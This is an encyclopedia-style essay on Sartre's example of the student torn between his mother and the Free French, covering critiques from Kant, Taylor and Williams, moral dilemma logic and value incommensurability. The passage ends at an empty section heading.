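# Sartre's student: the choice between his mother and the Free French

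## The student's situation and Sartre's argument

Sartre's student is a young man used as an example in moral philosophy. He lived in occupied France and had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving the country to fight with the Free French. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980) told the story in a public lecture in Paris in October 1945, published in 1946 as *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. Sartre said the young man was a pupil who had come to him for advice. He argued that no moral doctrine, feeling, sign or adviser could make the choice for the student, who had to invent his own answer.

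### The case

Germany defeated France in the summer of 1940 and occupied first part of the country, then all of it, while a French government at Vichy collaborated. General Charles de Gaulle left for London and gathered the Free French forces, which kept fighting on the Allied side. The student's family was similarly divided. His father was quarrelling with his mother and leaned towards collaboration. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him, a feeling Sartre considered somewhat primitive but generous. His mother lived alone with him, grieving over her elder son's death and her husband's half-treason. The student knew that if he disappeared or died, she would fall into despair.

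He also knew how little might come of leaving. The road to England ran through Spain, where he could sit in a camp indefinitely. If he did get to England or Algiers, somebody might put him in an office to fill in forms. (Algiers came under Allied control only in November 1942, so the conversation took place after that, if Sartre's details are exact.)

Sartre drew two contrasts from this. The first is between the effects of the two choices. Whatever the student did for his mother was sure to help her, but only her, whereas anything he did in order to fight was meant to serve a whole nation but might come to nothing. The second is between a morality of sympathy and personal devotion and one that is wider in scope but, Sartre added, more debatable. The two contrasts do not fully coincide. If a friend had offered the student safe passage to England and a place in a combat unit, his efforts to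 fight would have been less likely to fail, but he would still have had to choose between the two moralities. The student also described his motives less grandly than Sartre did. In the words Sartre reports, he weighed his wish for revenge and his longing for action and adventure against his mother, and did not mention France.

### The lecture and the idea of abandonment

Sartre gave the lecture on 29 October 1945, according to *L'intellectuel engagé*, a dossier from France's national library; some reprints wrongly date it to 1946. He was answering two groups of critics. Communists called existentialism a bourgeois philosophy of the isolated self that would leave people resigned to inaction. Catholics complained that he dwelt on the sordid side of human life, and that without God's commandments, which he rejected, people could do as they liked and nobody could condemn them.

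Reynolds and Renaudie, in *Jean-Paul Sartre*, describe Sartre's lecture as an accessible version of *Being and Nothingness*, his difficult treatise of 1943. Warburton, in *A student's guide to Jean-Paul Sartre's Existentialism and Humanism*, calls it probably the most widely read of his philosophical writings. According to an introductory note to a Spanish reprint, *El existencialismo es un humanismo* (2018), the Paris publisher brought it out without Sartre's consent, and according to the BnF he later disowned part of it. Thomas Baldwin, in *Sartre, Existentialism and Humanism* (2010), argues that readers are wrong to take it as the definitive statement of Sartre's philosophy, because he was simplifying for a wide audience and the text needs a good deal of qualification from his other writings. Some of the gaps in the argument about the student may therefore be there because Sartre was giving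 a popular talk.

The lecture starts from the formula "existence precedes essence". A craftsman who makes a paper-knife knows beforehand what it is for and how to make it, so the knife's essence, its defining purpose and recipe, comes before the knife. Believers think of God as such a craftsman and of human nature as his design. Sartre, an atheist, held that human beings have no such design: a person first exists, and then becomes what he makes of himself. Sartre called the consequence "abandonment", a favourite word of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. If there is no God, nobody has laid down values in advance that could justify what we do. Nor can anyone excuse an action by saying that he is made that way, if there is no fixed human nature. Sartre rejected the position of the French professors who, around 1880, proposed to drop God as a useless and costly hypothesis while keeping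 the duties to be honest and to bring up one's children unchanged. He then introduced the student as an example to help his audience understand abandonment.

### Christian charity and Kant's rule

Sartre argued that Christian doctrine could not settle the student's choice. A Christian should act with charity, love his neighbour, deny himself and take the harder road. But Sartre said nobody can determine a priori, meaning in advance and from the principle alone, which road is harder here, or whether the student's mother or the men already fighting have the greater claim on his love.

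Sartre quoted only the most general maxims of Christian theologians, who had considered such choices in more detail. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas devoted a section of his *Summa Theologiae* to the order of charity, which concerns whom one should love more and in what respect. He held that kin come first in matters of nature, fellow citizens in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield. He also taught that a child may not enter a religious order while his parents cannot manage without his support. This ruling comes close to the student's case and seems to favour his mother, but it leaves open whether a mother's despair is the kind of need Aquinas had in mind. The ranking of kin, citizens and soldiers applies within each sphere of life, whereas the student has to decide which sphere he ought to be in. Sartre could fairly reply that the theologians don't settle the student's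 choice, but they do bring him nearer to an answer.

Sartre deals even more briefly with Immanuel Kant, whose rule he gives as never to regard another person as a means, but always as an end. If the student stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks treating the men fighting on his behalf as means. If he goes, he treats the fighters as ends but risks treating his mother as a means. On this reading, both options break the rule.

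The reading leaves out the word "merely". In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant forbade using people *merely* as a means. Everyone uses bakers and postmen as means, and this does them no wrong as long as they are respected as people with purposes of their own. Kantians usually say that a person treats others merely as a means when he uses them in a way they could not agree to, for example by deceiving or coercing them. If the student goes to England, he does not use his mother for anything. Leaving her may be a failure to help, but that is a different kind of wrong, if it is wrong at all. The charge is stronger if he stays, because he then benefits from risks that other men take. But he could openly give those men his reason for staying, and he has not tricked or forced them into fighting.

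Kant also counted helping others among the imperfect duties. Everyone must make other people's happiness one of their ends, but they have some latitude over whom they help, how, and how much. Kant's theory therefore most likely permits the student either to stay with his mother or to join the Free French. On this reading, Kant does not condemn every available action, but Sartre is still right about much of what he argued, because knowing that both choices are permitted does not tell the student which to make.

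Sartre could also have applied a second Kantian test, whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. It is odd that he did not, because earlier in the lecture he had said that one ought always to ask what would happen if everyone did as one is doing. I doubt the test would have settled much. It seems possible to will that sons stay with mothers who would otherwise collapse, and also that young men fight an occupier. The result also depends a good deal on how the student words his principle.

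### Feeling, signs and advisers

If values are too abstract to settle a particular case, a person can fall back on instinct, as the student had tried to do before he came to Sartre. He would stay if he felt that he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, and go if he did not. Sartre objected that the student had no way to measure this feeling. A man may say that he loves a friend enough to sacrifice a certain sum of money for him, but he proves it only by giving up the money. Likewise, only staying would prove that the student loved his mother enough to stay, so he could not use that love to justify staying without arguing in a circle. Sartre added, crediting the novelist André Gide, that a real feeling is hard to tell apart from one that a person is merely acting out.

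Sartre had been thinking along these lines for years. In *The Transcendence of the Ego*, as Reynolds and Renaudie explain, he distinguished the experience of finding a man repulsive, which is certain while it lasts, from the statement "I hate him", which goes far beyond that experience and always remains doubtful. Love for one's mother would be like hatred in this respect, so no amount of introspection at one time could confirm it.

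But the student had more than one evening to judge by. He had been living with his mother, and had presumably given things up for her many times, or failed to. Those past deeds do not prove what he would do if he had to give up more, just as small loans to a friend do not prove a readiness to hand over one's savings, but they are evidence that makes some answers much more likely than others. Relying on them also avoids the circle, because the deeds that support the judgement are no longer the deed that the judgement has to justify. Sartre's own principle that there is no love apart from the deeds of love also supports treating past deeds as evidence.

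Sartre could have given a better reply, that the student could break with his past. Elsewhere in the lecture he says that a coward can always give up cowardice and a hero can stop being a hero. But this reply is about whether past love binds the student, while the argument from the circle was about whether the student could know how strong his love was. Sartre does not make the simpler objection to the student's plan, that a strong feeling can be a bad guide because a son may be desperately attached to a mother who would do perfectly well without him.

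Sartre next considered the believer who expects a sign. After the German army captured him in 1940, he got to know a Jesuit in prison. The man's father had died when he was a child and left him poor. He held a free scholarship at a religious school, where the staff kept reminding him that they had taken him in out of charity and passed him over for honours. He had an unhappy love affair at about eighteen and failed his military examination at twenty-two. He took these failures as a sign that God did not intend him for worldly success, and he joined the order. Sartre remarked that the same failures could have led the man to become a carpenter or a revolutionary, so the Jesuit alone decided what the sign meant. Sartre had already made the same point about Abraham, who had to decide for himself whether the angel ordering him to sacrifice his son was really an angel.

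Deciding what a sign means can be either working out its meaning or giving it one. A doctor who decides that a rash is measles is doing the first, since the decision doesn't make it measles. Each person has to do his own interpreting, but he can do it well or badly. The Jesuit's story is persuasive because it is hard to imagine any later event showing him that God had meant something else. Some of the student's situation was different. If he wondered how his mother would cope alone, he could ask her sister or her doctor, and their answers would be better or worse evidence however he chose to interpret them.

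Sartre also argues that choosing an adviser already means choosing, more or less, the advice. In occupied France some priests collaborated, some resisted, and some waited to see how the war would turn, so a person who chose one of them had a good idea of what he would say. The BnF records that after his release in 1941 Sartre helped to found a resistance group of intellectuals, without much success, and that from 1943 he wrote for the clandestine press. A student who knew this could guess what Sartre thought of the occupation, but not whether he would say "go" or "stay", because a teacher who hated the occupation could have recommended either. Sartre describes someone who looks for an adviser who will agree with them, but people also choose advisers for their judgement or knowledge, without knowing what they will recommend, and sometimes hear what they had hoped not to.

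### From the failed guides to every general morality

Sartre concluded that no rule of general morality can show a person what he ought to do. He supported this generalisation weakly, examining only two doctrines, each in a few lines and at its most abstract, and a single case whose two claims are unusually well matched. Even if both doctrines left the student with two options, they gave him some guidance by ruling out many others, such as informing on his neighbours to please his father's friends.

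Sartre never mentions several moral theories that could apply to the case. The most obvious is utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Sartre's own description includes what a utilitarian would compare, a sure benefit to one person and a small chance of contributing to a very large good. A utilitarian would ask how likely the student was to reach the Free French, how much one more recruit would add, and how badly his mother would suffer. The estimates would be rough, but they would still give some guidance. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), had proposed a list of distinct duties, including gratitude and beneficence, none of which always overrides the others. Aristotle had relied on the judgement of a person with practical wisdom and expected no rule to settle every particular case.

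Ross and Aristotle matter most here because they would have agreed with Sartre that no formula yields the answer, but denied that the student must therefore invent it. On their view, he has to weigh the claims in his own case, and he can weigh them rightly or wrongly. Sartre concluded from the lack of a rule that the student must invent his answer through a radical choice based on no prior value. He gave no argument against judgement as a third possibility.

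On a more generous reading, Sartre used the student only to illustrate his general claim, which he based on the earlier premise that without God no values are laid down in advance. This repairs the logic, but the failure of the guides then gives the premise no support. The professors of the 1880s would reject the premise and say that honesty is obligatory whether or not anybody legislated it, and Sartre ridicules them more than he refutes them. Near the end of the lecture he also says that God's existence would make no difference to his position. That remark fits the stories of Abraham and the Jesuit, in which a believer still has to interpret signs, better than it fits the premise.

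Sartre also kept some general standards. When he returns to the student late in the lecture, he poses a more modest challenge, asking by what golden rule the young man could have decided "in perfect peace of mind". He then says that all that counts is whether a person invents his answer in the name of freedom, and that nobody can make his own freedom his aim without also aiming at other people's. He held that two opposite choices can both pass this test. He did not conclude that aiming at other people's freedom favours joining the fight against an occupier, though it might seem to give that choice some support.

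### Naville's objection

Pierre Naville, a Marxist who took part in the discussion printed after the lecture, thought that Sartre had let the student down. His main complaint was that existentialism seemed to be the old liberalism in an anguished form, whereas he wanted a philosophy of commitment to tell people in 1945 which party to join. He saw the same evasion in the story of the student, who he thought should have been given an answer. Naville would have asked about the student's age, abilities, money and relations with his mother. He would then have given a definite opinion, though only a probable one that might have proved wrong in practice, and would certainly have urged him to do something.

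Questions like these could have changed the choice. Sartre does not say whether the mother had other relatives or whether the student was fit to fight. He also does not mention joining the Resistance inside France as an option, although he speaks of priests who belonged to it and had himself tried to organise a resistance group. Joining would have exposed the mother to reprisals and the risk of losing her son, so it may not have resolved the student's dilemma, but it is the kind of possibility an adviser would raise.

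Sartre replied that someone who comes for advice has already chosen the answer. He said that in practice he could well have advised the student, but the young man was seeking freedom and Sartre wanted to let him decide. He added that he had known what the student would do, and that the student did it.

Sartre concedes a good deal in the discussion. In the lecture, his only possible reply is that the student is free and must choose, because no morality supplies another answer. In the discussion, he has advice to give but withholds it out of respect for the student's freedom. That is quite a good reason for a teacher to withhold advice, but the advice might still have been sound. And if Sartre could foresee the decision, something about the young man already showed which way he leaned before he acted, although Sartre had made action the only measure of his feelings. Sartre can still insist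 that predicting a choice is different from justifying it. Yet a student who has made up his mind before he asks for advice is hard to recognise as the one in the lecture, who hesitates between two moralities and finds nothing to help him choose. Sartre did not name the student, and he did not say in either the lecture or the discussion whether the young man left for England or stayed with his mother.

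## Whether the student's choice can create his values

When Sartre told the student to invent his answer, he was asking for a radical choice, one that rests on no prior value or reason. This could mean that the student already has reasons on both sides but nothing to rank them, or that he has no reasons until he picks, so that his mother's need comes to matter because he stays. Sartre held the second view. He said that when a military leader orders an attack, the option the leader takes has value only because he chooses it. Sartre answered the complaint that nobody can take self-chosen values seriously by saying that he was very sorry, but with God the Father gone, somebody had to invent them.

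### Caprice and the work of art

Critics thought that on this view the student might as well toss a coin. Sartre denied it, and contrasted his position with Gide's gratuitous act, which has no motive. Gide, he said, does not know what a situation is. The student is in a situation because he has this mother and faces this occupying army. If he puts off deciding, he has in effect stayed with her, so he cannot avoid choosing, and he is responsible for the result. That makes the choice serious, but it doesn't rule out his making it on a whim.

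Sartre's comparison with art answers the criticism better. Nobody asks what picture a painter ought to paint, or blames him for ignoring rules set beforehand. A painting's values appear in its coherence and in how the finished work relates to what the painter wanted to create, so nobody can judge it until it is done. The student also has no rule to follow, and Sartre thought neither choice would be irresponsible.

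Painters without rules do not apply paint at random, so the comparison does count against the coin toss. But a painter who scrapes off a patch of red because it looks wrong is responding to something on the canvas. If the student decides in that way, he is using something like the judgement Aristotle relied on, not creating values from nothing. Lueck, in *Moral Dilemma and Moral Sense*, reaches a similar view by drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of Sartre's generation. According to Merleau-Ponty, a writer looking for the right words has a vague sense of what he wants to say, tries phrases, and sometimes finds one that fits. He is neither copying out a finished thought nor making up a meaning. Lueck thinks that people who talk over a moral problem are doing much the same, and that when it suddenly becomes clear to them, something in the situation has been guiding them.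 This is suggestive, though people can also feel sudden clarity about a bad decision.

Sartre also had a psychological answer to the charge of caprice. Morriston points out in *Sartre* (1977) that Sartre thought even a kind of determinism was more human than a philosophy that cannot tell freedom from chance. Sartre held that particular decisions express a "fundamental project", a person's basic direction in life. In the lecture he says that a man's decision to marry or to join a party usually expresses an earlier and more spontaneous choice. The student's decision would then make sense as part of the life he was already leading. But the earlier choice cannot rest on a prior value either, so critics can raise the charge of caprice against that choice too.

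### The limits Sartre sets

Sartre did not approve of every choice. He held that a man who says that his passions drove him, or who invents a theory that he could not have acted otherwise, is deceiving himself about his freedom. Sartre at first offered this as a judgement that the man has made an error, not as a moral judgement. He thought it the same kind of error to say that certain values impose themselves on us. On this view, the student deceives himself if he stays with his mother and says that a son has no choice in such matters, but not if he stays and says that he has decided to put devotion first.

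The other limit is moral, since the student must choose in the name of his own freedom and other people's. Sartre argued that once a man sees that values depend on him, he can will only freedom, as the foundation of them all. Baldwin, in *Sartre, Existentialism and Humanism*, finds the step from a man's own freedom to everyone else's plainly unsatisfactory. Sartre used "freedom" for an uncaused will, for the absence of any moral authority over us, and for the achievement of someone who understands both and lives accordingly. If Sartre is right, everybody already has an uncaused will and nobody is under a moral authority, so neither of these can depend on other people. The achievement might depend on them, but Sartre gives no reason in the lecture to think so. He did better in his notebooks of 1947–48, where he traced self-deception to growing up in a world that other people dominate, and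 concluded that nobody can escape it alone.

Baldwin also raises a more damaging problem about self-deception. Illusions can be comforting, so a person who sees his freedom clearly still needs a reason not to hide it from himself again. He has one if he already values clear-sightedness. But then his choice depends on a value, whereas Sartre wanted values to depend on choices. So there is at least one value that the student does not create. In *Rethinking Existentialism*, Webber (2023) reads Sartre as accepting such a value, since on this reading Sartre holds that human freedom is objectively valuable and is the foundation of every other value.

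Sartre illustrated his moral limit with two women from novels. In George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, Maggie Tulliver gives up Stephen, the man she loves, because he is engaged to someone else. La Sanseverina, in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma*, believes that passion gives people their real worth. Sartre thought that La Sanseverina, in Maggie's place, would have sacrificed the fiancée, and would have sacrificed herself just as readily if passion had required it. He called the two moralities opposed but equivalent, because both women aim at freedom above all. He also imagined one woman who gives up her lover out of resignation and another who takes him out of sexual desire. These women act as Maggie and La Sanseverina would, but he considered their cases entirely different.

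Sartre's test therefore concerns how a person chooses. A son who stayed out of fear and called it devotion would fail it, as would one who left out of boredom and called it patriotism. An honest son could pass whether he stayed or left. The test excludes some actions, since the student could hardly help the occupier in the name of everyone's freedom, but it does not help him decide between his mother and the Free French. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this a familiar difficulty for philosophers who place absolute value on how a choice is made and not on what is chosen. Baldwin calls it a major omission that Sartre never explained how people are to arrive at the values that suit their situation.

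### Taylor's objection

On Sartre's account of self-deception, the student is mistaken if he believes that his mother and his country both have claims on him whatever he decides. Yet without that belief, he would have had little to ask advice about. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor raised this as an objection in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?" (1985).

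Taylor's own theory starts from strong evaluation, which is judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy, not only as stronger or weaker. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer 2018) gives the example of someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because he feels like it, and who can change his mind tomorrow without fault. Someone who leaves his ice cream to save a drowning child thinks that saving the child is worth more, and if he stopped caring about drowning children, he could not dismiss this as a change of taste. In his later book *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor says that the standards for such judgements are not made valid by our desires or choices.

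His objection to Sartre can be set out in steps:

1. The student faces a cruel dilemma, and not merely two plans that both appeal to him.
2. It is a dilemma only because both claims, his mother's and that of the fight, already bind him.
3. If he had created the claims by choosing, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring one of them void.
4. He cannot end it like that.
5. So he did not create the claims by choosing, although he may still have to choose which one to act on.

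Taylor says the student's situation is "a dilemma only because the claims themselves are not created by radical choice" (quoted in Middelkoop 2020, *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*). Middelkoop thinks Sartre's basic mistake was to ground all reasons for choosing in the person who chooses. If the student alone decides what has moral weight, it is hard to see how he could ever face a dilemma.

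The third step needs some defence, because people can create obligations that they cannot cancel. A man who promises to repay a loan chooses to put himself under an obligation, and he cannot then declare it void. But his promise binds him because people ought to keep their promises and because the lender has a claim against him. Sartre cannot appeal to either reason if every value depends on the student's choice. The objection therefore works against Sartre, though not against everyone who thinks that people can bind themselves.

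The argument shows only that the claims on the student exist before this particular choice. They could still have come from his upbringing, or from years of living with his mother, rather than from God or the nature of things. Taylor also did not think that a formula would settle the matter. In his view, a person who questions his deepest evaluations has no fixed yardstick, only an unstructured sense of what is important that he tries to put into words. Middelkoop complains that Taylor did not give enough argument for there being no yardstick. Taylor agrees with Sartre that no rule decides for the student, but denies that the student must therefore invent the values he decides by.

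### Commitments that he keeps renewing

Sartre's best reply draws on *Being and Nothingness*, where, as Webber explains, he held that we find reasons in the world because of projects we have already taken up. A "keep off the grass" sign gives someone who wants to avoid trouble a reason to obey it, but someone who enjoys defying authority may see it as a reason to walk on the grass. The student might then feel bound to his mother because he has made looking after her one of his projects, and bound to fight because he has taken up his brother's cause. Both claims precede his decision, as Taylor says, but he created them and keeps them binding by renewing them.

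The reply also explains why the student cannot just decide that one of his values no longer binds him. A person's projects form a network, and he may be unwilling to accept how giving up one would affect the others. If the student stopped caring what happened to his mother, he would have to change much else about himself.

But Sartre also held that projects have no inertia of their own and cannot resist a genuine intention to change them. So the student remains in his dilemma only because he keeps endorsing both projects, which raises the question of why he does so when it causes him such distress. He would probably say that his mother matters whatever he endorses, but that answer is inconsistent with Sartre's view. Webber adds that Sartre never explained what being committed to a project consists in. A gambler can decide to stop and then bet at the next opportunity, and most people are committed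 to staying alive without ever having decided to, so commitment cannot just be an explicit decision.

Simone de Beauvoir, Sartre's companion and fellow existentialist, had a better account. In her view, which Webber calls sedimentation, a project settles into a person the longer he pursues it. It gains influence over what he notices and feels, and he can wear it away only slowly, by acting against it again and again. The student could not drop his concern for his mother in an evening because years of caring for her had made it part of him. This rescues the idea that the claims come from his own commitments, but it gives up radical choice, because on the night he decides he already has values that he cannot remove by deciding. It also explains why he feels bound better than whether he is bound. A man can nurse a grudge for years until it is just as hard to shake off, and still have no good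 reason to act on it. (Ruth Chang's proposal that commitment can create reasons is more limited than Sartre's.)

### Two duties that he cannot both fulfil

If the claims bind the student before he chooses, perhaps he ought to stay and also ought to go. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma: a person ought to do each of two things and cannot do both. Kant thought it inconceivable, because a duty makes an action necessary and two opposed actions cannot both be necessary. Many later philosophers agreed that something in the idea was contradictory. The contradiction takes some work to find. Let A be staying with his mother and B joining the Free French:

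1. He ought to do A.
2. He ought to do B.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. If he ought to do something, he can do it ("ought implies can").
5. If he ought to do A and he ought to do B, he ought to do both A and B (the agglomeration principle).

Statements 1, 2 and 5 imply that he ought to do both, and 4 then implies that he can, which contradicts 3. The first three statements are consistent by themselves, and, as Fives (2024) notes, philosophers who reject moral conflicts need both agglomeration and "ought implies can" to derive a contradiction from them.

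In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The student's mother has a claim that he stay and the Free French have a claim that he come, but nobody has a claim that he be in two countries at once. However, if the student ought to buy his mother's food and ought to pay her rent, he surely ought to do both, and without agglomeration that no longer follows. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers Williams's solution too crude for this sort of reason and proposes combining two duties only when the person can carry out both together, which preserves the ordinary cases and still blocks the contradiction.

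In 1962 E. J. Lemmon had instead treated dilemmas as a counterexample to "ought implies can", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. On that view, one could say that the student ought to do both and will fall short through no fault of his own. Williams's approach seems closer to the predicament, because the student was never trying to do both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument against dilemmas, one that does not rely on agglomeration. It assumes that when a person ought to do something, he also ought to do whatever that necessarily involves. Joining the Free French necessarily involves leaving his mother, so if the student ought to join, he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both required and forbidden, which most logicians refuse to allow. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the assumption. They can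 say that leaving his mother is an unwelcome consequence of doing what he ought, not something he ought to do. This is plausible here, but the assumption is harder to give up than agglomeration.

In 1980 the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defined a set of moral rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The student's two rules meet this definition, because he could have both looked after his mother and done his duty to his country if Germany had not invaded. His dilemma therefore comes from the circumstances and not from his rules. Marcus showed that a morality can allow dilemmas without being incoherent. Her argument does not help the student decide, however, and many philosophers want a moral theory that people can use to choose between two actions.

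### Moral remainder

Consistency shows only that the student could have two duties. Williams based his argument that people really do have conflicting duties on what happens after they choose. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs conflict gives up at least one as false, but when he satisfies one of two conflicting desires, the other usually survives. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. The moral remainder is the claim that still stands after a person has acted on the other one, together with the regret that fits it. In Lueck's example, a man breaks a lunch appointment to take his sick cat to the vet. He thinks he did right, but he also thinks he should make it up to his friend.

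The student will probably feel guilty about his mother if he goes to England, and about the men fighting if he stays. If guilt would be appropriate in either case, and guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, then he does wrong whichever he chooses. Philippa Foot objected that having a feeling does not show that the belief behind it is true. Terrance McConnell thought that people in these situations feel regret at having no good option and mistake it for guilt. Marcus answered that such redescriptions were inaccurate, because people report guilt even when they believe they did right.

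She also imagined someone who can save only one of two identical twins and has no moral reason to prefer either. Alan Donagan replied that the rescuer has a duty to save one or the other, not a separate duty to each, so he does everything he ought to do by saving one. It is less natural to say that the student has a single duty to stay or go, because his mother and the Free French have different kinds of claims on him.

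The student's guilt is weak evidence that he must do wrong whichever he chooses. If he leaves, he ought to write to his mother, explain himself, and find somebody to look in on her, partly because he left. These duties seem better evidence that her claim on him survives his choice. W. D. Ross could accept them without admitting a full dilemma, since he thought that an outweighed duty still counts for something. But they are difficult to reconcile with radical choice. If the student's decision to go gave going its value, and nothing gave value to staying, he would have no reason to think that he still owed his mother anything.

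### Choosing for all mankind

Sartre also said that a man who chooses for himself chooses for everyone. In his examples, a worker who joins a Christian trade union to affirm that people should resign themselves to their lot wills resignation for everyone, and a man who marries commits humanity to monogamy. Sartre argued that we always choose what we think is better, and that nothing can be better for us unless it is better for everyone. But if the student lays down a general rule whatever he does, this seems inconsistent with telling him that no general rule can guide him.

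The two statements are consistent if the student has no law to obey before he chooses but makes one by acting. Baldwin compares this with the view of the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who held in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that moral judgements prescribe actions rather than describe facts. For Hare, anyone who says he ought to do something must also say that others ought to do it in relevantly similar situations. Most British and American readers, including Alasdair MacIntyre, have placed Sartre close to this position. Baldwin thinks these readers are only partly right, because Sartre treated honesty with oneself and respect for other people's freedom as values with a rational basis.

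According to Lueck, Hare reached a very different conclusion about hard cases in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He thought that our moral intuitions are too simple for some situations, and that the right answer is the one an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses would reach by reasoning. Sartre also thought that ordinary moral ideas are too simple for the student's case, but he did not think there was already an answer for a better-informed reasoner to find.

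Sartre's claim that opposite choices can be equivalent raises a harder problem. If the student stays and thereby wills that every son in his position should stay, he must think that a son exactly like him who left did wrong. Yet Sartre says that Maggie and La Sanseverina are equally justified. He can avoid the conflict by making only the manner of choosing universal, so that everyone should choose freely and honestly, and he does say that the content of morality varies while its form is universal. But his examples of the trade union and monogamy concern content. Their premise, that choosing for oneself is choosing for everyone, is also doubtful, because the student could decide that it was better for him to stay without thinking that another son would be wrong to go.

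### Sartre's retreat

Webber finds that by the end of the 1940s Sartre had given up his early theory that a person can change his projects whenever he genuinely intends to. In "Black Orpheus", his preface to an anthology of poems by black French-speaking writers, Sartre accepted that people inherit an outlook from their culture and can abandon it only by sustained effort. This was close to Beauvoir's view.

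Sartre was more outspoken in a 1969 interview with New Left Review. He had been rereading a note to a collection of his plays, in which he said that a man is always free to choose whether to be a traitor, whatever the circumstances. "It's incredible," he told himself, "I actually believed that!" He blamed the war. During the Resistance a Frenchman was for the Germans or against them, and the only real problem was whether he had the courage to accept the risks. Sartre had concluded that a choice is always possible, and he now called this false. He said he had later created a character to refute himself, Heinrich in *The Devil and the Good Lord* (1951). Heinrich can side neither with the Church, because it has deserted the poor, nor with the poor, because they have turned away from the Church. He wants to choose, but his situation has made him a living contradiction.

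The student hardly fits Sartre's memory of the war as a simple test of courage. He was against the Germans whichever choice he made, and his difficulty was that his mother needed him too. In this he resembles Heinrich, except that the student could still act on one of the claims on him. In the interview, Sartre withdrew the belief that a choice is always possible, which is different from the belief that a choice creates its own values. But he also described freedom more modestly than he had in the lecture. His example was the writer Jean Genet, whom other people had made a thief. Genet said "I am a thief", and this small change was the start of his becoming a poet. Sartre said that freedom was no triumph in such a life, and that it had only marked out certain routes that were not open to Genet at the start.

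## Why the choice is hard: incommensurable options or moral uncertainty

Even if both claims bind the student before he chooses, it is unclear why he cannot tell which is stronger. There are at least four explanations, and each leads to different advice:

- He does not know what will happen. He should find out more, or estimate the odds.
- The two options are equally good. He may as well toss a coin.
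- The options are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. More facts may not help, and a coin seems out of place.
- He does not know which morality is correct. He should think harder about ethics, and if time runs out he needs some way of acting on his doubts.

More than one of these could be true of the same young man.

### Removing the doubt about consequences

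Later writers often leave out the student's doubt about whether he would reach a combat unit or end up in a Spanish camp. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the student well-informed estimates of what he could contribute and how miserable his mother would be, and adds that the choice would still be hard if he could predict both exactly. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection that opens with the student, say that lack of knowledge is not the problem and that asking friends or experts would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the contrary view that the choice is hard only because the consequences are uncertain. On that view, the student ought to fight if he were certain to make a difference to Germany's defeat, and ought to stay if he would make almost none.

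The revised story is useful because it separates a conflict of values from a shortage of facts, but it drops Sartre's contrast between a sure effect and a doubtful one. Whether the choice stays hard also depends on what the facts are. The British philosopher John Broome, in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, imagines a range of versions of leaving. Leaving is better if the journey is easy and the student's contribution is likely to be great, and staying is better if the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail. The choice is hard only in the versions between these.

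If the student had known he would end up in the Spanish camp, he would not have been torn for long. Uncertainty about the outcome may therefore have been a larger part of his difficulty than the retellings suggest. It was probably not all of it, because even if we knew the outcome would be middling, and exactly how much his mother would suffer and how much he would help the Free French, we could still not know what to advise.

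### The small-improvement test

If the student knows the consequences and finds neither option better, the two might be equally good. One way to test this is to improve one option slightly, for example by finding him a guide who makes the crossing into Spain a little safer. If the options had been equal, this would make leaving better, so if he still does not find it better, they were not equal. Wang applies this small-improvement test to the student and expects that he would still have no preference if he could contribute slightly more to the fight. In 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz called this pattern the mark of incommensurability.

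In an invented example, staying scores 8 out of 10 for devotion to the student's mother and 2 for the national cause, while leaving scores 3 and 7. If the two scores have equal weight, both options average 5. Raising leaving's score for the national cause to 7.5 breaks the tie, because its average rises to 5.25. So if the correct weights were exactly equal, even the smallest improvement to one option would end the student's difficulty.

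Now suppose instead that any weight on devotion from 0.4 to 0.6 is morally permissible, with the remainder going to the national cause.

| Weight on devotion | Staying (8, 2) | Leaving (3, 7) | Leaving, improved (3, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Leaving wins at a weight of 0.4 and staying wins at 0.6, with or without the improvement. If a larger improvement raised leaving's score for the national cause above 9.5, leaving would win at every permissible weight.

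Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give a similar account of incommensurable options in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They developed it for a puzzle about comparing populations of different sizes, so applying it to Sartre's student extends it. On their account, there are often several admissible ways of weighing the things that matter, and each produces a permissible ordering of the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If the orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable.

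Hájek and Rabinowicz add that this comes in degrees, depending on how many of the orderings agree. If every weight in the invented range counts equally, half of them favour leaving at first and about 62 per cent do after the improvement. If leaving scored 9 for the national cause, about 92 per cent would favour it, and one could call it "almost better" than staying. This seems right, since the student should feel more inclined to leave as the route gets safer, even before leaving is clearly better.

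The range of weights is an assumption, so the model does not show that the student's options really are incommensurable. Someone who thinks that a son must give devotion a weight of at least 0.8 would find the choice easy. But the model does show that a choice can be hard even if values exist. Andersson and Herlitz say that because neither option is at least as good as the other, the student could invent a solution. They reach Sartre's conclusion without his premise that nothing has value until someone chooses it.

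### Parity and commitment

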